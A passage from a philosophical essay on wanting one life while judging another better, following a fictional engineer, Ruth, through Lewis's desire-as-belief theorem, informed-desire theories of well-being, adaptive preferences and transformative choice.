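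Frankfurt had foreseen the problem. He held that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of any higher order. And if the commitment is what matters, Ruth could commit herself to going without forming any desire about her desires.

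Watson thinks this is closer to how people deliberate. When Ruth first heard about the programme, she may have had no desire to go. She asked whether it was worth doing, a question about the programme and not about herself. Once she had decided that it was, her reasons for going were also reasons to hope that she would act on her desire to go. On this account, her second-order volition matters because it comes from her judgement about the two lives, not because it is second-order.

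This criticism seems right about Frankfurt, but it matters little for Jeffrey or Sen, because we can use their rankings to describe a conflict without claiming that the higher ranking ought to win. In Sen's example, a meta-ranking might have some authority because the person ranks her possible preferences by a moral view she already holds, but that authority comes from the moral view.

### Could wanting something be believing it good?

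Lewis introduced his problem with an example in which your philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You believe appointing Meane would be good, all things considered, so you vote for Meane. A belief seems to have moved you to act against your desire. Lewis agreed with David Hume that nothing moves us except desire, so he said you must also have had a desire to do what was good, even if you felt no warmth about it.

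Hume's opponents could say that believing something is good motivates us as a desire would, or at least that a rational person with that belief must have a matching desire. This is stricter than the view that whatever we desire seems good to us, because it ties the strength of the desire to the strength of the belief.

Lewis tested the idea with decision theory, which represents how strongly a person believes something by a probability, P, and how strongly she desires it by a value, V. The value of A is the average value of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Suppose Ruth thinks that if she goes, the programme has a 60% chance of succeeding, which she values at 1, and a 40% chance of failing, which she values at 0.25. The value of going is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

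Lewis called his target the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A is good)

If Ruth is 80% sure that it would be good to go, her desire to go should have a strength of 0.8. Values have to run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, and this simple version treats everything as either good or not. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, stress that Lewis took "A is good" to be one fixed proposition, whose probability has to match the strength of the desire for A in every rational state of mind, including after a person learns something new.

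Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person values A, which later writers call Invariance. Ruth's example shows why this is plausible. Her 0.7 is based on the chance of success if she goes, and that chance is still 60% once she knows she is going.

The thesis and Invariance together have a surprising consequence:

1. Before Ruth learns A, the thesis implies that V(A) = P(A is good).
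2. After she learns A, the thesis implies that V(A) equals her new probability that A is good, which is P(A is good, given A).
3. By Invariance, V(A) is the same before and after.
4. So P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A).

The last line means that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent, so learning that A is true doesn't change how likely she thinks it is that A is good. This independence may hold for some propositions at some times, but the problem is that it must continue to hold whatever she learns.

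### The contradiction in numbers

Suppose Ruth hears that her town may build a new reservoir. She has no idea whether it will, or whether a reservoir would be good, so she thinks the four possible cases are equally likely. She then learns that either the town will build the reservoir or building it would be good, or both. This rules out the case in which the town doesn't build it and building it wouldn't be good. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising beliefs, keeps the probabilities of the other three cases in the same proportions.

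| | At first | After learning "built or good" |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that the reservoir is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that it is good, given that the town builds it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

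At first the desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance don't conflict, since both probabilities in the last two rows are 1/2. After Ruth's discovery, the reservoir is good in two of the three remaining cases, so by the thesis she should want it to degree 2/3. If she also learns that the town will build it, only the first two cases are left. The probability that the reservoir is good falls to 1/2, and by the thesis her desire should fall to 1/2 as well. But by Invariance, learning that the reservoir will be built can't change how much she wants it, so her desire has to be both 2/3 and 1/2, which is impossible.

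The cases needn't be equally likely. Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the proof works whenever all four have some chance of being true, and that a thesis that needed one of them to be impossible would hardly be worth defending. Requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't help either. Hájek and Pettit point out that the two numbers can differ greatly, and either can be the larger. If Ruth had learned instead that the first case was false, the probability that the reservoir is good would be 1/3, but the probability that it is good given that the town builds it would be 0.

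Lewis thought we should give up the thesis, because he considered conditionalisation too well established to reject. Most of his critics have also wanted to keep conditionalisation, and have looked for the mistake elsewhere.

### Expecting good instead of believing in it

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that neither side needed the desire-as-belief thesis in the first place. He thinks a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

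V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

Ruth's 0.7 for going has this form if the value of each outcome is how good the world would be. The probabilities in the formula are already conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change them, and A doesn't have to be independent of "A is good".

Broome's thesis also allows for degrees of goodness, which are needed for a separate reason. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), an early draft of a paper by Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, describes a sailing trip on which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good and that saving both would be good, but saving both is about twice as desirable. If an outcome's desirability is just your degree of belief that it is good, saving both can have a desirability of at most 1, so saving Ann can have at most about 1/2. You could then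 be no more confident that saving her would be good than that a coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, you could be no more confident that saving any one of them would be good than that a die will land on six. Broome's view avoids this problem because you can be sure that either outcome would be good and still expect twice as much good from saving both friends.

This example is more persuasive than Lewis's proof because it needs no assumptions about learning. It shows that how strongly a person desires something depends both on how good she thinks it is and on how sure she is that it is good.

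A drawback of Broome's solution is that Humeans can accept it too. They can say that people's desires determine how good an outcome is, while their opponents say that something else does. Lewis responded similarly to Huw Price's proposal that the strength of a desire for A should match the probability that A is good, given A. In the reservoir example, that probability is 1/2 throughout. Lewis replied that Price's view amounts to saying that all rational people aim at a single objective good, which he had not set out to attack and did not try to refute.

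Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, defends the original thesis by arguing that, if it is true, the belief that A is good must already be a conditional belief of this kind, whose strength is the probability that something good happens, given A. On this view, Lewis was wrong to treat "the reservoir is good" as an independent proposition that could be true or false in each of the four cases. Lewis could reply with his earlier argument that no single proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell notes that philosophers still dispute that argument, and that it would be a different objection from the one Lewis gave.

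### Letting "good" depend on the person

Hájek and Pettit find a gap in Lewis's proof. He assumed that "the reservoir is good" expresses the same proposition throughout, but on some views of ethics, what it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. For example, if it means "I approve of the reservoir", its truth depends on Ruth's attitudes. When she learns something, her attitudes may change, and "good" may then apply to a different set of cases. The probability that the reservoir is good could therefore continue to match her desire.

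Lewis had considered this escape and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". For almost any degree of desire we can find some proposition with the same probability, but that gives us no reason to call it the proposition that the desired thing is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories give us a reason. Many consequentialists think that the right option for a person is the one from which she should expect the most good, given her beliefs. Which option counts as "right" then depends on her beliefs and can change as she learns.

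The escape makes disagreement harder to understand. If Ruth says that going is good and means that she approves of it, her sister can say that it isn't good without contradicting her. Hájek and Pettit reply that people usually assume they have similar minds, so a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has missed something, and they still have something to discuss. This reply works better for "right" than for "good", since people who disagree about what to expect can compare their evidence. The escape also makes it harder to understand how Ruth changes her own mind. If "going is good" meant one thing last week and another today, she may have answered two different questions instead of changing her answer to one.

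### Rejecting Invariance

Whether learning that something is true can change how much we want it depends partly on what we mean by wanting. Economists often measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it. Ruth might give up a week's pay to get the reservoir built, but nothing once the town had built it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue on similar grounds in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that Invariance is false and conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using.

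That theory was Jeffrey's. On its usual interpretation, V measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Something certain to be true is no news at all, so it always has the same value, normally zero. For any proposition A, this gives

V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A) = 0

Suppose that, for a patient waiting for an operation, surviving is 100 points better than dying. If her chance of survival is 50%, the news that she will survive is worth 50 and the news that she won't is worth −50. If the chance is 99%, the good news is worth only 1, because she expected it, and the bad news is worth −99. The difference between living and dying is 100 points in both cases. But the value of the good news approaches zero as she becomes surer that she will survive, which violates Invariance.

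This defeats Lewis's proof if desire is a matter of how welcome the news would be, or of what someone would give up. It is less convincing if we are asking how good the person thinks the thing is. The patient doesn't think survival is less good at 99% than at 50%. Bradley and Stefánsson can agree, because they explain in their draft that only the numbers have changed and her ranking of the possible outcomes may stay the same. Invariance is also not an obvious mistake, since Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* lists Jeffrey himself among the philosophers who assume it, or something close to it.

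Giving up Invariance doesn't rescue the simple thesis, because the example of Ann and Bob in the water still counts against it. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version of the thesis with many degrees of goodness. They also find, as Hájek and Pettit do, that the propositions about goodness can't stay fixed as a person learns.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that we can sometimes keep both the thesis and Invariance. They separate facts, such as whether the town builds a reservoir, from evaluative matters, such as whether a reservoir would be good. If a person's beliefs about the two are independent and she only learns facts, those beliefs stay independent and no contradiction arises. Ruth's discovery in the example, "The town will build it or it would be good", mixed fact and evaluation. That is an odd thing to find out, and Williams doubts that a rational person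 could learn just any proposition in this way.

But ordinary facts often bear on whether something is good. If Ruth reads that similar reservoirs have flooded villages, she will think this one less likely to be good. Bradley and List therefore regard the thesis as most defensible when A is a complete description of the facts, including any floods. Where what is true and what is good are correlated, they think Invariance loses its appeal. In their example, athletes are judged by their results in a decathlon. Someone who expects to do well in the high jump and badly in the 100 metres may prefer a scoring system that favours jumpers. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, her preference may reverse.

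Another response measures desire by what an action would bring about rather than by what it would be evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest that Hume's opponents could escape Lewis's argument this way. Williams shows that several popular versions of this approach lead to the same contradiction, at least for people who know the relevant chances or how outcomes depend on their actions.

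### Lewis's theorem and Ruth's conflict

Lewis's theorem is about what rationality can require, so it doesn't prove that people can want what they judge to be worse. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if the thesis were about ordinary people, everyday experience of confused desires would be enough to refute it without a theorem. The evidence that Ruth wants one thing and judges another to be better is what she feels and says.

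The theorem doesn't even show that a person's desires and judgements must differ at any one time. Ruth's desire for the reservoir and her belief that it was good could both be 1/2 at the start, and the contradiction appeared only when she revised her beliefs. Her conflict about the post is different, because it can last through an evening when she learns nothing new.

The theorem also doesn't show that Ruth's conflict is rational. Suppose her own estimates of how good each outcome would be give staying a value of 0.5 and going a value of 0.7. If Broome is right, a fully rational person with those estimates would want to go more than to stay, so Ruth needs to correct either her wish to stay or her estimates.

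## What a fully informed person would judge

Ruth has never spent ten years abroad, so her conflict may come partly from ignorance. If she knew what each life would be like, she might want the one she judged better. To correct for this kind of ignorance, philosophers have proposed either asking people who have lived both lives or asking what Ruth would want if she had all the relevant facts.

### Judges who have tried both lives

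In Book IX of *The Republic*, Plato divides the soul into a part that learns, a part that gets angry and wants to win, and a part with appetites, which loves money because money buys what it wants. Different parts rule different people, so there are lovers of wisdom, honour and gain. Each says their own life is the most pleasant. The lover of honour, for example, thinks that learning that brings no distinction is "all smoke and nonsense". Socrates, who leads the conversation, says they disagree about which life is more pleasant, not about which is better or more honourable, so he wants a judge to rank the lives by how they feel.

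His argument needs a premise that he doesn't state, which a class discussed in Pomona College's *The Answer to Glaucon*. It is the second one here:

1. The best judge of which life is pleasantest is whoever has the most experience, wisdom and reason.
2. Someone who has experienced two kinds of pleasure can compare them better than someone who has experienced only one.
3. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood. He knows the pleasure of honour too, since wise people have admirers just as rich and brave people do.
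4. The other two have not known the pleasure of understanding the truth.
5. People judge by reasoning, and reasoning is what philosophers do.
6. So we should trust the philosopher, who puts his own life first, the soldier's second and the money-maker's last.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Two of the Pomona students doubted that philosophers experience other kinds of lives. Erginel notes that Plato distinguishes the pleasures special to a philosophical life from those that philosophers share with other people. A money-maker's life may have special pleasures too, and a philosopher who has enjoyed being paid hasn't had the pleasure of building a business over thirty years.

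Even a judge who had tried all three lives could be biased by his own. If he loves wisdom most, he will have tried making money as someone who doesn't care much about it. Similarly, a footballer who has tried swimming but always hated it can't tell us what swimming is like for people who love it. Socrates admits that if wealth were the criterion, the lover of gain would be the most trustworthy judge. He has good grounds for choosing reason instead, since judging is a kind of reasoning, but even a good reasoner knows only how each pleasure felt to him.

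In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill replaced Plato's single judge with everyone who has experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more valuable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, it is of higher quality. When the judges differ, the majority decides. Mill thought we have no better way to decide even which of two pains is worse. He was confident that people who knew both kinds of pleasure would choose a life that used their higher faculties. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and held that the fool disagrees because he knows only one kind of pleasure.

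Many people seem to know both higher and lower pleasures and choose the lower. Mill replied that some of them give in to temptation, knowing the higher pleasure is more valuable. Others start out with high ideals and become lazy and selfish. He believed that these people had already lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he called "a very tender plant". This may well be true of someone who has worked double shifts for twenty years and can no longer concentrate on a novel. But Mill needs evidence of the lost capacity other than the choice itself, because if calmly preferring the lower pleasure disqualifies a judge, none of the remaining judges can disagree with him.

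Ruth could try Mill's method by talking to engineers who have worked both abroad and at home. Suppose seven out of ten say their years abroad were better. She might have missed people who gave up after six months and people who never came back. Even with a perfect sample, she would learn only what most engineers prefer, and she may not be like most of them. She needs a judge who knows both lives and is otherwise as much like her as possible.

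### Informed desires and informed advice

In modern accounts, the judge is Ruth herself with better information. These accounts began as repairs to the simple desire theory, which says it is good for people to get what they want. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues) gives the example of a very thirsty person who wants to drink a glass of liquid soap because he thinks it is lemonade. Drinking it would satisfy his desire but hardly do him good.

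In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that a person would have after taking in all the relevant information. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without pressure or reward from others. The desire for the soap would vanish at once, but a heroin addict's craving might survive, because an addict can know all about the drug and still crave it.

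Peter Railton's 1986 account treats a person's fully informed self as an adviser to the person as they actually are. On this account, as Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

Heathwood gives an example of how full information can change the answer. If he knew everything, he might love opera. As things are, he prefers baseball and would dislike every minute of an evening at the opera. The table gives made-up scores for how much he would enjoy each evening, both as he is and if he knew everything.

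| | Opera | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed Heathwood | 9 | 5 |
| Actual Heathwood | −4 | 7 |

If what is good for Heathwood is whatever he would want for himself with full information, he should go to the opera. Railton's adviser would look at the second row and choose the baseball game for him. A follower of Brandt could reply that the informed Heathwood wants to go to the opera only as someone who can appreciate it. But then we have to ask Railton's question, which is what the informed Heathwood wants for someone who can't.

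The difference matters for Ruth too. A fully informed Ruth would speak the local language perfectly, so she wouldn't be lonely and might want to go. The actual Ruth would arrive knowing only forty words of it, so her adviser might want her to stay at home.

Railton's formula is about what the adviser would want me to want. Shemmer argues that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, so I must have some rational way to acquire the desire. This limits the advice to what the adviser could reliably get across to me. Suppose Ruth would come to love the work for reasons that nobody can explain to someone who hasn't done it. The adviser couldn't reasonably want her to want it, even though the work might be very good for her. Heathwood avoids this problem by stating the view in terms of what the adviser would want her to get.

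One problem with that version, Heathwood points out, is that the adviser might find the person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish him ill. We could require the adviser to aim only at the person's well-being, as Richard Arneson suggests. But that would make the account circular, because it would define what is good for a person as what someone who wanted what is good for that person would want. In Ruth's case, the adviser is more likely to be too generous to other people. An informed Ruth would know exactly which children were going to die, and might want the actual Ruth to go for their sake. Going would then count as good for Ruth, however miserable it made her. Telling the adviser to consider only Ruth's own good would make the account circular again.

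The circularity is a serious fault in a definition of well-being, but a less serious one in a method for working out what to do. People often ask themselves what a well-informed friend would advise, and they get useful answers without defining well-being.

### Could one person know both lives?

To compare Ruth's lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each would be like for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the writer gwern, divides it into cases. If the adviser doesn't live the lives, she may miss something that can be learnt only by experience. If the adviser does live them, she either remembers each life while living the next or forgets it.

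Suppose the adviser lives out the whole of Ruth's life in the town and still remembers it when she starts the life abroad. Ruth would go abroad at 38, missing her friends and wondering whether she had made a mistake. The adviser would not feel the same, because she remembers growing old with those friends, so she never finds out what going would be like for Ruth.

Suppose instead that she forgets each life before she starts the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. She can now live each life as Ruth would. But she may judge the life in the town clearly better when she finishes it, and the life abroad clearly better when she finishes that one, particularly since a way of life can change what a person values. She then needs a way to combine the two verdicts, which she can't get from either life.

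Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their personality, and the traits that let someone appreciate a quiet life may stop them from appreciating a dangerous one. An adviser who could appreciate everything would need a personality very unlike Ruth's, so it is less clear why Ruth should listen to such an adviser.

Gwern replies that Sobel's argument assumes the judge must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, an adviser with incomplete information could be good enough. Ordinary comparisons are often easy, as in an example from the discussion of gwern's outline. Alice spends a day reading a good book while Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, and nobody needs to live through both days to know which is better. Anton Tupa, whose thesis gwern also describes, doubts that a judge has to adopt the viewpoint of the person living a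 life, because knowing the facts about that life may be enough.

These replies work well if the adviser is trying to discover something that is true whatever she thinks. But on Brandt's and Railton's accounts, the informed verdict is what makes one life better for Ruth, so an imperfect adviser can be approximately right only about what a perfect one would say. If Sobel is right that there couldn't be a perfect adviser, the defence fails. It seems better to admit that some lives can't be ranked, as another reader of gwern's outline suggests. If some equally well-informed versions of Ruth would recommend going and others staying, neither life is better for her. This is reasonable, but it gives her no recommendation in just the sort of case where she wanted help.

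### The same facts in a different order

Suppose Ruth could be perfectly informed, so that she knew how every lonely evening would feel and how many children the wells would save. She might still judge that going was better and want to stay. Information would have saved Romeo, who thought Juliet was dead, but it wouldn't have helped Mina, who knew that her exam was on Monday and watched television anyway. Brandt might answer that Ruth's wants would change if she pictured the children vividly and often enough. Perhaps they would, but picturing her sister eating alone just as vividly could strengthen her wish to stay.

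David Velleman raised this kind of objection to Brandt's view in 1988. We can represent the same facts in many ways, and different representations can affect us differently. "Forty in a hundred wells fail" and "sixty in a hundred wells keep working" give Ruth the same information, but one may leave her less keen to go than the other. Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't settle which to use. Brandt could let her consider all of them, but she would have to do so in some order.

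Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks the order in which a person experiences things might matter a great deal. Someone who reads one novel or meets one friend before another may end up with quite different values, even if they eventually read and meet them all. The essay is about what a person should value, which includes more than their own good, so it applies to Ruth's judgement about the better life as well as to her well-being.

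A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Ruth divides 100 points between important work and closeness with people she loves, and her score is the number she gives to work. She judges that going is better if her score is above 50 and that staying is better if it is below 50. She has two experiences. Visiting a cholera ward moves her score halfway to 100, and being nursed by her friends through an illness moves it halfway to 0.

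| Order | At first | After one experience | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then illness | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Stay |
| Illness, then ward | 50 | 25 | 62.5 | Go |

Thinking about the two experiences again doesn't help. If each reminder has the same effect as the original experience, her score will settle into alternating between about 33 and 67. If she instead averaged the two experiences' scores of 100 and 0 equally, the order wouldn't matter, but she would finish at 50 with no verdict. So whether more reflection settles the question depends on how she reflects.

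Some information may also change people in ways they would object to beforehand. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert them too might call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but would call it insight afterwards. If being fully informed includes having read the novel, the altruist's informed self is an egoist.

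Excluding any influence that would have worked whatever its content would rule out a speaker who can persuade people of anything, but it would also rule out ordinary attachments. Carlsmith notes that most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up in one. Ruth would probably have loved another town as much after fifteen years there, and this doesn't make her love for her own a kind of brainwashing. The test would also fail to exclude the novel, whose influence depends on its content.

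### A self too different to trust

Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed person would be much like anyone we know. His own informed self might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold that much information. He imagines asking this "galaxy Joe" to describe an ideal world. Galaxy Joe describes patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, computing something that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

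Galaxy Joe may see something that Carlsmith is missing, or he may have changed so much that his tastes are foreign to Carlsmith. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire theories start from the intuition that the aims by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own aims. If galaxy Joe decides what is good for Carlsmith, the theory loses much of its appeal.

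One response is to require less information. Brandt limited it to what the science of the person's own day could provide. Gwern reports Don Loeb's objection that this makes a person's good depend too much on when they live. Scientists in 1900 could have told a smoker very little about lung cancer, but smoking was still bad for him. It might be better to require only the facts that bear on the particular choice. Ruth needs to know how long the wells last, but not what it is like to be a soldier in ancient Athens. We would then need to say which facts bear on her choice, though in practice people often agree about that.

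### Why correct desires at all?

In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch (2005) raises a more basic problem for subjectivists, who hold that a person's good depends on their own attitudes. We keep a watch's batteries charged so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Likewise, someone who thinks that things are good for us independently of our desires has a reason to want those desires to be well informed. But if our desires make things good for us, it is hard to see why they would need to be well informed.

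Sobel attacks full-information accounts, but he has defended subjectivists' appeal to information. He argues that people want a thing because of what they think it is like, and information helps ensure that they want it as it really is. If a thirsty man wants lemonade, telling him that his glass contains soap serves a concern he already has. This is a good reason to correct people's mistakes about their options, but it doesn't justify turning people who like baseball into people who like opera.

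The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealising can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Idealising could mean giving Ruth new facts about the wells or asking her to make her existing values consistent, and a subjectivist might have a reason to do one without the other.

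Heathwood thinks idealising is a mistake, partly because it can recommend things that the actual person would hate, like his evening at the opera. He also argues that the simple desire theory can deal with badly informed desires without idealising them. In his example, a thirsty hiker called Audie drinks from a stream without knowing that it contains parasites. The full-information theory implies that drinking did her no good, because she wouldn't have wanted to drink if she had known. Heathwood thinks that quenching her thirst was good for her in itself but that weeks of cramps and nausea outweighed it, so the simple theory already implies that she is worse off overall. This seems the neatest solution for Audie and for the man with the soap. On this view, the opinion of Ruth's informed self would only be evidence about which life would satisfy more of the desires she will have.

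### Choosing how to reflect

People who still want the informed verdict to determine what is good have to choose a way of reflecting, since different ways may lead to different verdicts. Carlsmith considers three possible bases for that choice. The facts alone don't seem to be enough. Even if Ruth knew them all, she would still have to decide whether to trust the view she takes when calm or the one she takes when moved, and how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong feeling about her sister.

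Ruth could rely on the methods she already trusts. Suppose she trusts long walks alone, but her sister thinks Ruth talks herself into things on those walks. If Ruth's current trust settles which methods are right, she can't be wrong about the walks, though she might well wonder whether she is. She may also be torn between two methods, just as she is torn between the two lives.

Finally, she could use the methods she would choose after reflecting properly. This is circular unless we already know what proper reflection is. Nor is a method justified just because people approve of it after using it, since someone who was brainwashed could be grateful for it. Adding further checks only postpones the problem. If ten copies of Ruth thought about her choice for a thousand years, we would still need a reason for using ten copies rather than a hundred.

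Carlsmith accepts that the methods may agree about a lot. Hardly any informed version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks. If nearly every informed version of Ruth rejected a third job, in a city she disliked, she would have good reason to turn it down. The methods are more likely to disagree about whether she should stay or go, since each option has a lot in its favour.

Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their informed selves as advisers they are free to ignore. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every way of reflecting led to it. This is convincing when different ways of reflecting lead to different selves, because something other than reflection then has to decide, but less so when they all agree. If every informed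 version of Ruth wished she had gone, and none of them had been tricked or brainwashed, she would need a very good reason to stay.

Ruth could take a month's leave, work on the programme and see what she thinks when she gets home, instead of trying to imagine a version of herself who knows everything. She would still know little about the tenth year, but she would care about nearly all the same things as she did before she left.

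## When a way of life changes the person who judges it

Ten years abroad might change what Ruth cares about, while a month would change it very little. People often come to prefer the life they lead, so how they rank two lives can depend on which one they are already living.

### Contentment and sour grapes

Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that he is doing well just because he is happy. The example is also awkward for theories that rely on preference, because a man who has stopped wanting better food and shorter hours may have most of what he wants.

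Sen found evidence of this in health reports from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows were more often malnourished than widowers, but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers (Begon, 2015, *What are Adaptive Preferences?*). A health service that prioritised patients by their complaints would have treated the men first. Some widows may have used the words differently, as people do with satisfaction scales. But many were accustomed to giving up food for their husbands and children, and had probably learnt to expect less.

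Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that has changed to fit the options a person has. His example was Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Elster thought the fox was irrational because his preference changed without his noticing why. Elster would not have objected if the fox had admitted that he couldn't reach the grapes and deliberately learnt to like a fruit that grew lower down.

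Martha Nussbaum thinks this misidentifies what makes a changed preference a problem. Most adults have given up hope of becoming the world's best opera singer or basketball player, often without ever deciding to, and they are usually better off for it. For Nussbaum, a changed preference is a problem only when people come to prefer something they shouldn't, such as a life of physical abuse. She therefore needs a list of things that matter in any life. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), she accepts that her list contains many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism partly by arguing that governments should give people the opportunity to have these things and let them decide whether to take it.

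### Is it an insult to call a preference adaptive?

Suppose a woman tells an aid worker that she is content to let her husband control the money. If the aid worker dismisses this as an adaptive preference, he seems to tell her that she doesn't know what she wants. Critics say the label treats people as "defective agents" and gives officials an excuse to ignore those who already have little say. Begon adds that Nussbaum's method for drawing up her list of capabilities looks circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list, but their preferences seem to count as reliable only if they favour what is on it.

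Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but denies that the people who have them are irrational. According to a review by Ann Cudd of Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing.
- We believe the person might change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

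None of this implies that the person is deluded. Khader also warns outsiders that they often mistake other things for adaptive preferences. A woman who risks HIV infection because she is afraid to anger her husband has decided to accept unprotected sex to keep her income and physical safety, not because she prefers it. Khader wants aid workers to learn about such reasons by discussing with people what a good life would be for them.

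Cudd objects that Khader draws a factual conclusion from moral premises. It may be disrespectful, or useless, to tell people that their preferences are not their own, but that doesn't show that the preferences are their own. Cudd also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person has simply made a rational choice in bad conditions.

Begon distinguishes between what is in a person's interests in her circumstances and what she is entitled to, which helps with this second question. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be doing what is best for her, especially if they will look after her later. Her preference is then a good guide to her interests in those circumstances, but a bad guide to how much food she is entitled to. We also can't infer from it how she would rank a life in which the whole family had enough to eat, because she doesn't have that option.

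Khader's third condition suggests testing a person's preference by letting her live in better conditions and seeing whether it changes. The result would be good evidence if she had been hungry and now had enough food. It would be weaker evidence if both lives were decent but each tended to produce its own preferences, because her new circumstances might have shaped her new opinion as much as her old circumstances shaped the old one.

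### Two lives that are each better than the other

The philosopher Krister Bykvist has shown that such changes cause trouble even when nobody is deprived or deceived. In his example, someone is thinking of getting married and knows that whichever life they choose, they will prefer the other. We can call this person Owen and set out the argument as follows:

1. One life is better for Owen than another if and only if he prefers it.
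2. If Owen marries, he will prefer the single life.
3. If he stays single, he will prefer the married life.
4. Which life is better for him doesn't depend on which one he leads.
5. By steps 1 and 2, if he marries, the single life is better for him. By steps 1 and 3, if he stays single, the married life is better.
6. By step 4, each of these verdicts holds whatever he does. So each life is better for him than the other, which is impossible.

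The contradiction also arises if Owen would be glad of whichever life he chose. A fully informed adviser wouldn't remove it, because Owen already knows how his preferences would change. But he has several ways to resolve the contradiction, which we can compare by giving each life a made-up score for how much he would like it.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Owen if he marries | 6 | 8 |
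| Owen if he stays single | 7 | 3 |

He could give up step 4 and say that which life is better depends on which one he leads. This view is consistent, but it implies that whichever life he leads will be the worse one, so it can't help him choose.

He could rely only on the preferences he has now. If he now wants to marry, marriage is better by that standard. But he may be married for forty years, and his preferences during those years would not count.

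Bykvist's own proposal is to judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, not by how they would have felt about it had they never led it. Owen should then compare the 6 in the top left of the table with the 3 in the bottom right, and marry. Heathwood's theory similarly ranks lives by how well each satisfies the desires the person would have in it. The drawback is that Owen has to give up step 1, because marriage is better for him even though he would rank it second once married. He also has to assume that a 6 from one version of himself means the same as a 6 from the other.

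This solution is attractive in Owen's case but doesn't work for Sen's contented man. If he has learned from hardship to want very little, he might give his life a 9. To avoid this result, we could drop preferences and judge lives by an objective list of goods. With such a list we could see what the man lacks, but we might also recommend marriage to someone who would dislike every year of it.

### Choosing a life you can't imagine

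Owen can compare 6 with 3 only if he knows roughly what the numbers would be. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some important choices nobody can know this in advance. Her main example is whether to have a first child.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you have to go through it to know what it is like. She illustrates this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learnt all the physical facts about colour. Mary still learns something new when she first sees red, and until then she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. A personally transformative experience greatly changes what it feels like to be you, perhaps by replacing some of your deepest preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is only epistemically transformative, but Paul thinks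 that for most people having a child is transformative in both ways.

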